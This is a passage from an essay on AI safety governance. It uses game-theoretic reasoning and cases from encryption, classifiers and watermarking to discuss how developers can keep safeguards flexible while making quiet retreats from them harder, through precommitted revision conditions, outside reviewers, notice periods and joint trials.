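Running two systems takes money and time. In the example, a company that gains 2 million from reversible adoption can spend up to that amount on the overlap before waiting becomes the better choice. Hybrid encryption requires little of either by comparison, though users with slow connections face longer delays.

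Some people still want to drop the older half of these hybrids. A cryptographer writing on the cr.yp.to blog (2026) objected in June that this would remove a "low-cost mitigation" that companies already use widely. NIST's final transition plan lets organisations keep hybrids after 2035, according to *Latest Quantum Security, PQC, Post-Quantum, Crypto-Agility News* (2026). The overlap could be more of a burden for AI safeguards, because two sets of auditors would need help from the same few engineers.

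Rivals may also take a temporary practice less seriously. In the assurance game, a company needs a two-thirds chance that its rival will act, so it will wait if the rival is running a trial that it is as likely to drop as to continue. But the rival's trial matters less if the company can hedge too. If early adoption costs each of them 2 million instead of 6 million, and gives each 4 million, both should act whatever the other does. Weak signals are a bigger problem for measures that stay expensive even with hedging, such as long pauses.

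The most serious drawback of a flexible practice is that a company can drop it when it becomes inconvenient. When S is zero, the company loses nothing by abandoning a safeguard, whether its reason is good or bad. Google had little to gain by cheating in its trial, since no product launch depended on the result. Anyone using the test version of Chrome could also open a panel and see whether the new method was on. An AI company whose launch is late has much more to gain from quietly cancelling an audit.

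### Making retreats harder than corrections

A developer should be able to correct a mistake easily but find it hard to back away from a safeguard that works. It can get closer to this by promising how it will change its rules, while leaving the rules open to change.

A developer can promise in advance to revise a safeguard under stated conditions. For example, it might say that it will drop a classifier if the classifier blocks more than 1% of harmless biology questions, or if a replacement stops at least as many attacks in the same test. Outsiders could then check whether either condition had been met. No company can list every good reason for a change, so it will also need a way to handle reasons it didn't foresee.

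An outside reviewer could fill that gap by applying the old and new rules to the company's past models and looking for decisions that would have come out differently. If the new rule would have allowed a release that the old one blocked, and the company has no new evidence that the release was safe, the change is probably a retreat. The reviewer only has to publish an opinion on the change, not approve each method in advance. That opinion will be more credible if the company can't dismiss the reviewer for it.

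A company could also promise 60 days' notice before it weakens a rule, while letting stricter rules take effect at once. SB 53 allows a company to explain a change up to 30 days after making it. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before having to meet it. Under a 60-day promise, it would have had to announce the change by 23 March, early enough for critics to respond before the release.

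Requiring notice is a drawback when the old rule is harmful, because the company has to keep following it for two more months. An emergency exception would help, if the company had to publish its reasons within a few days and let the reviewer examine them. The notice period must also apply to changes in the notice rule itself, or the company could delete that rule just before making a change it would have delayed.

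### Where hedging fails

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't update the safeguards on other people's copies, so a review date is useless and any hedging has to come before publication. The developer could offer the model through its own interface for several months, see how people misuse it, and publish the weights only if the results are reassuring. Similarly, later improvements in encryption can't protect an encrypted message that someone recorded in 2015.

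Other safeguards do little until most companies use them. A key exchange works only if both ends of the connection support it, so Google could run its 2016 trial alone only because it owned both the browser and the servers. An AI company that marks its generated images doesn't control other companies' image generators. If ten companies have equally popular generators and one starts marking its output, 90% of AI images remain unmarked, so a missing mark is almost no evidence that a photograph is real. The company would learn how to apply the marks and how easily people can remove them, but the public would gain very little.

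Rivals could run a joint trial of such a safeguard with a common review date. But if each can leave at any time, each has to guess whether the others will stay, and the trial may collapse before anyone has learned much. They would do better to agree that members can leave only on the review date, though they would give up some flexibility until then.
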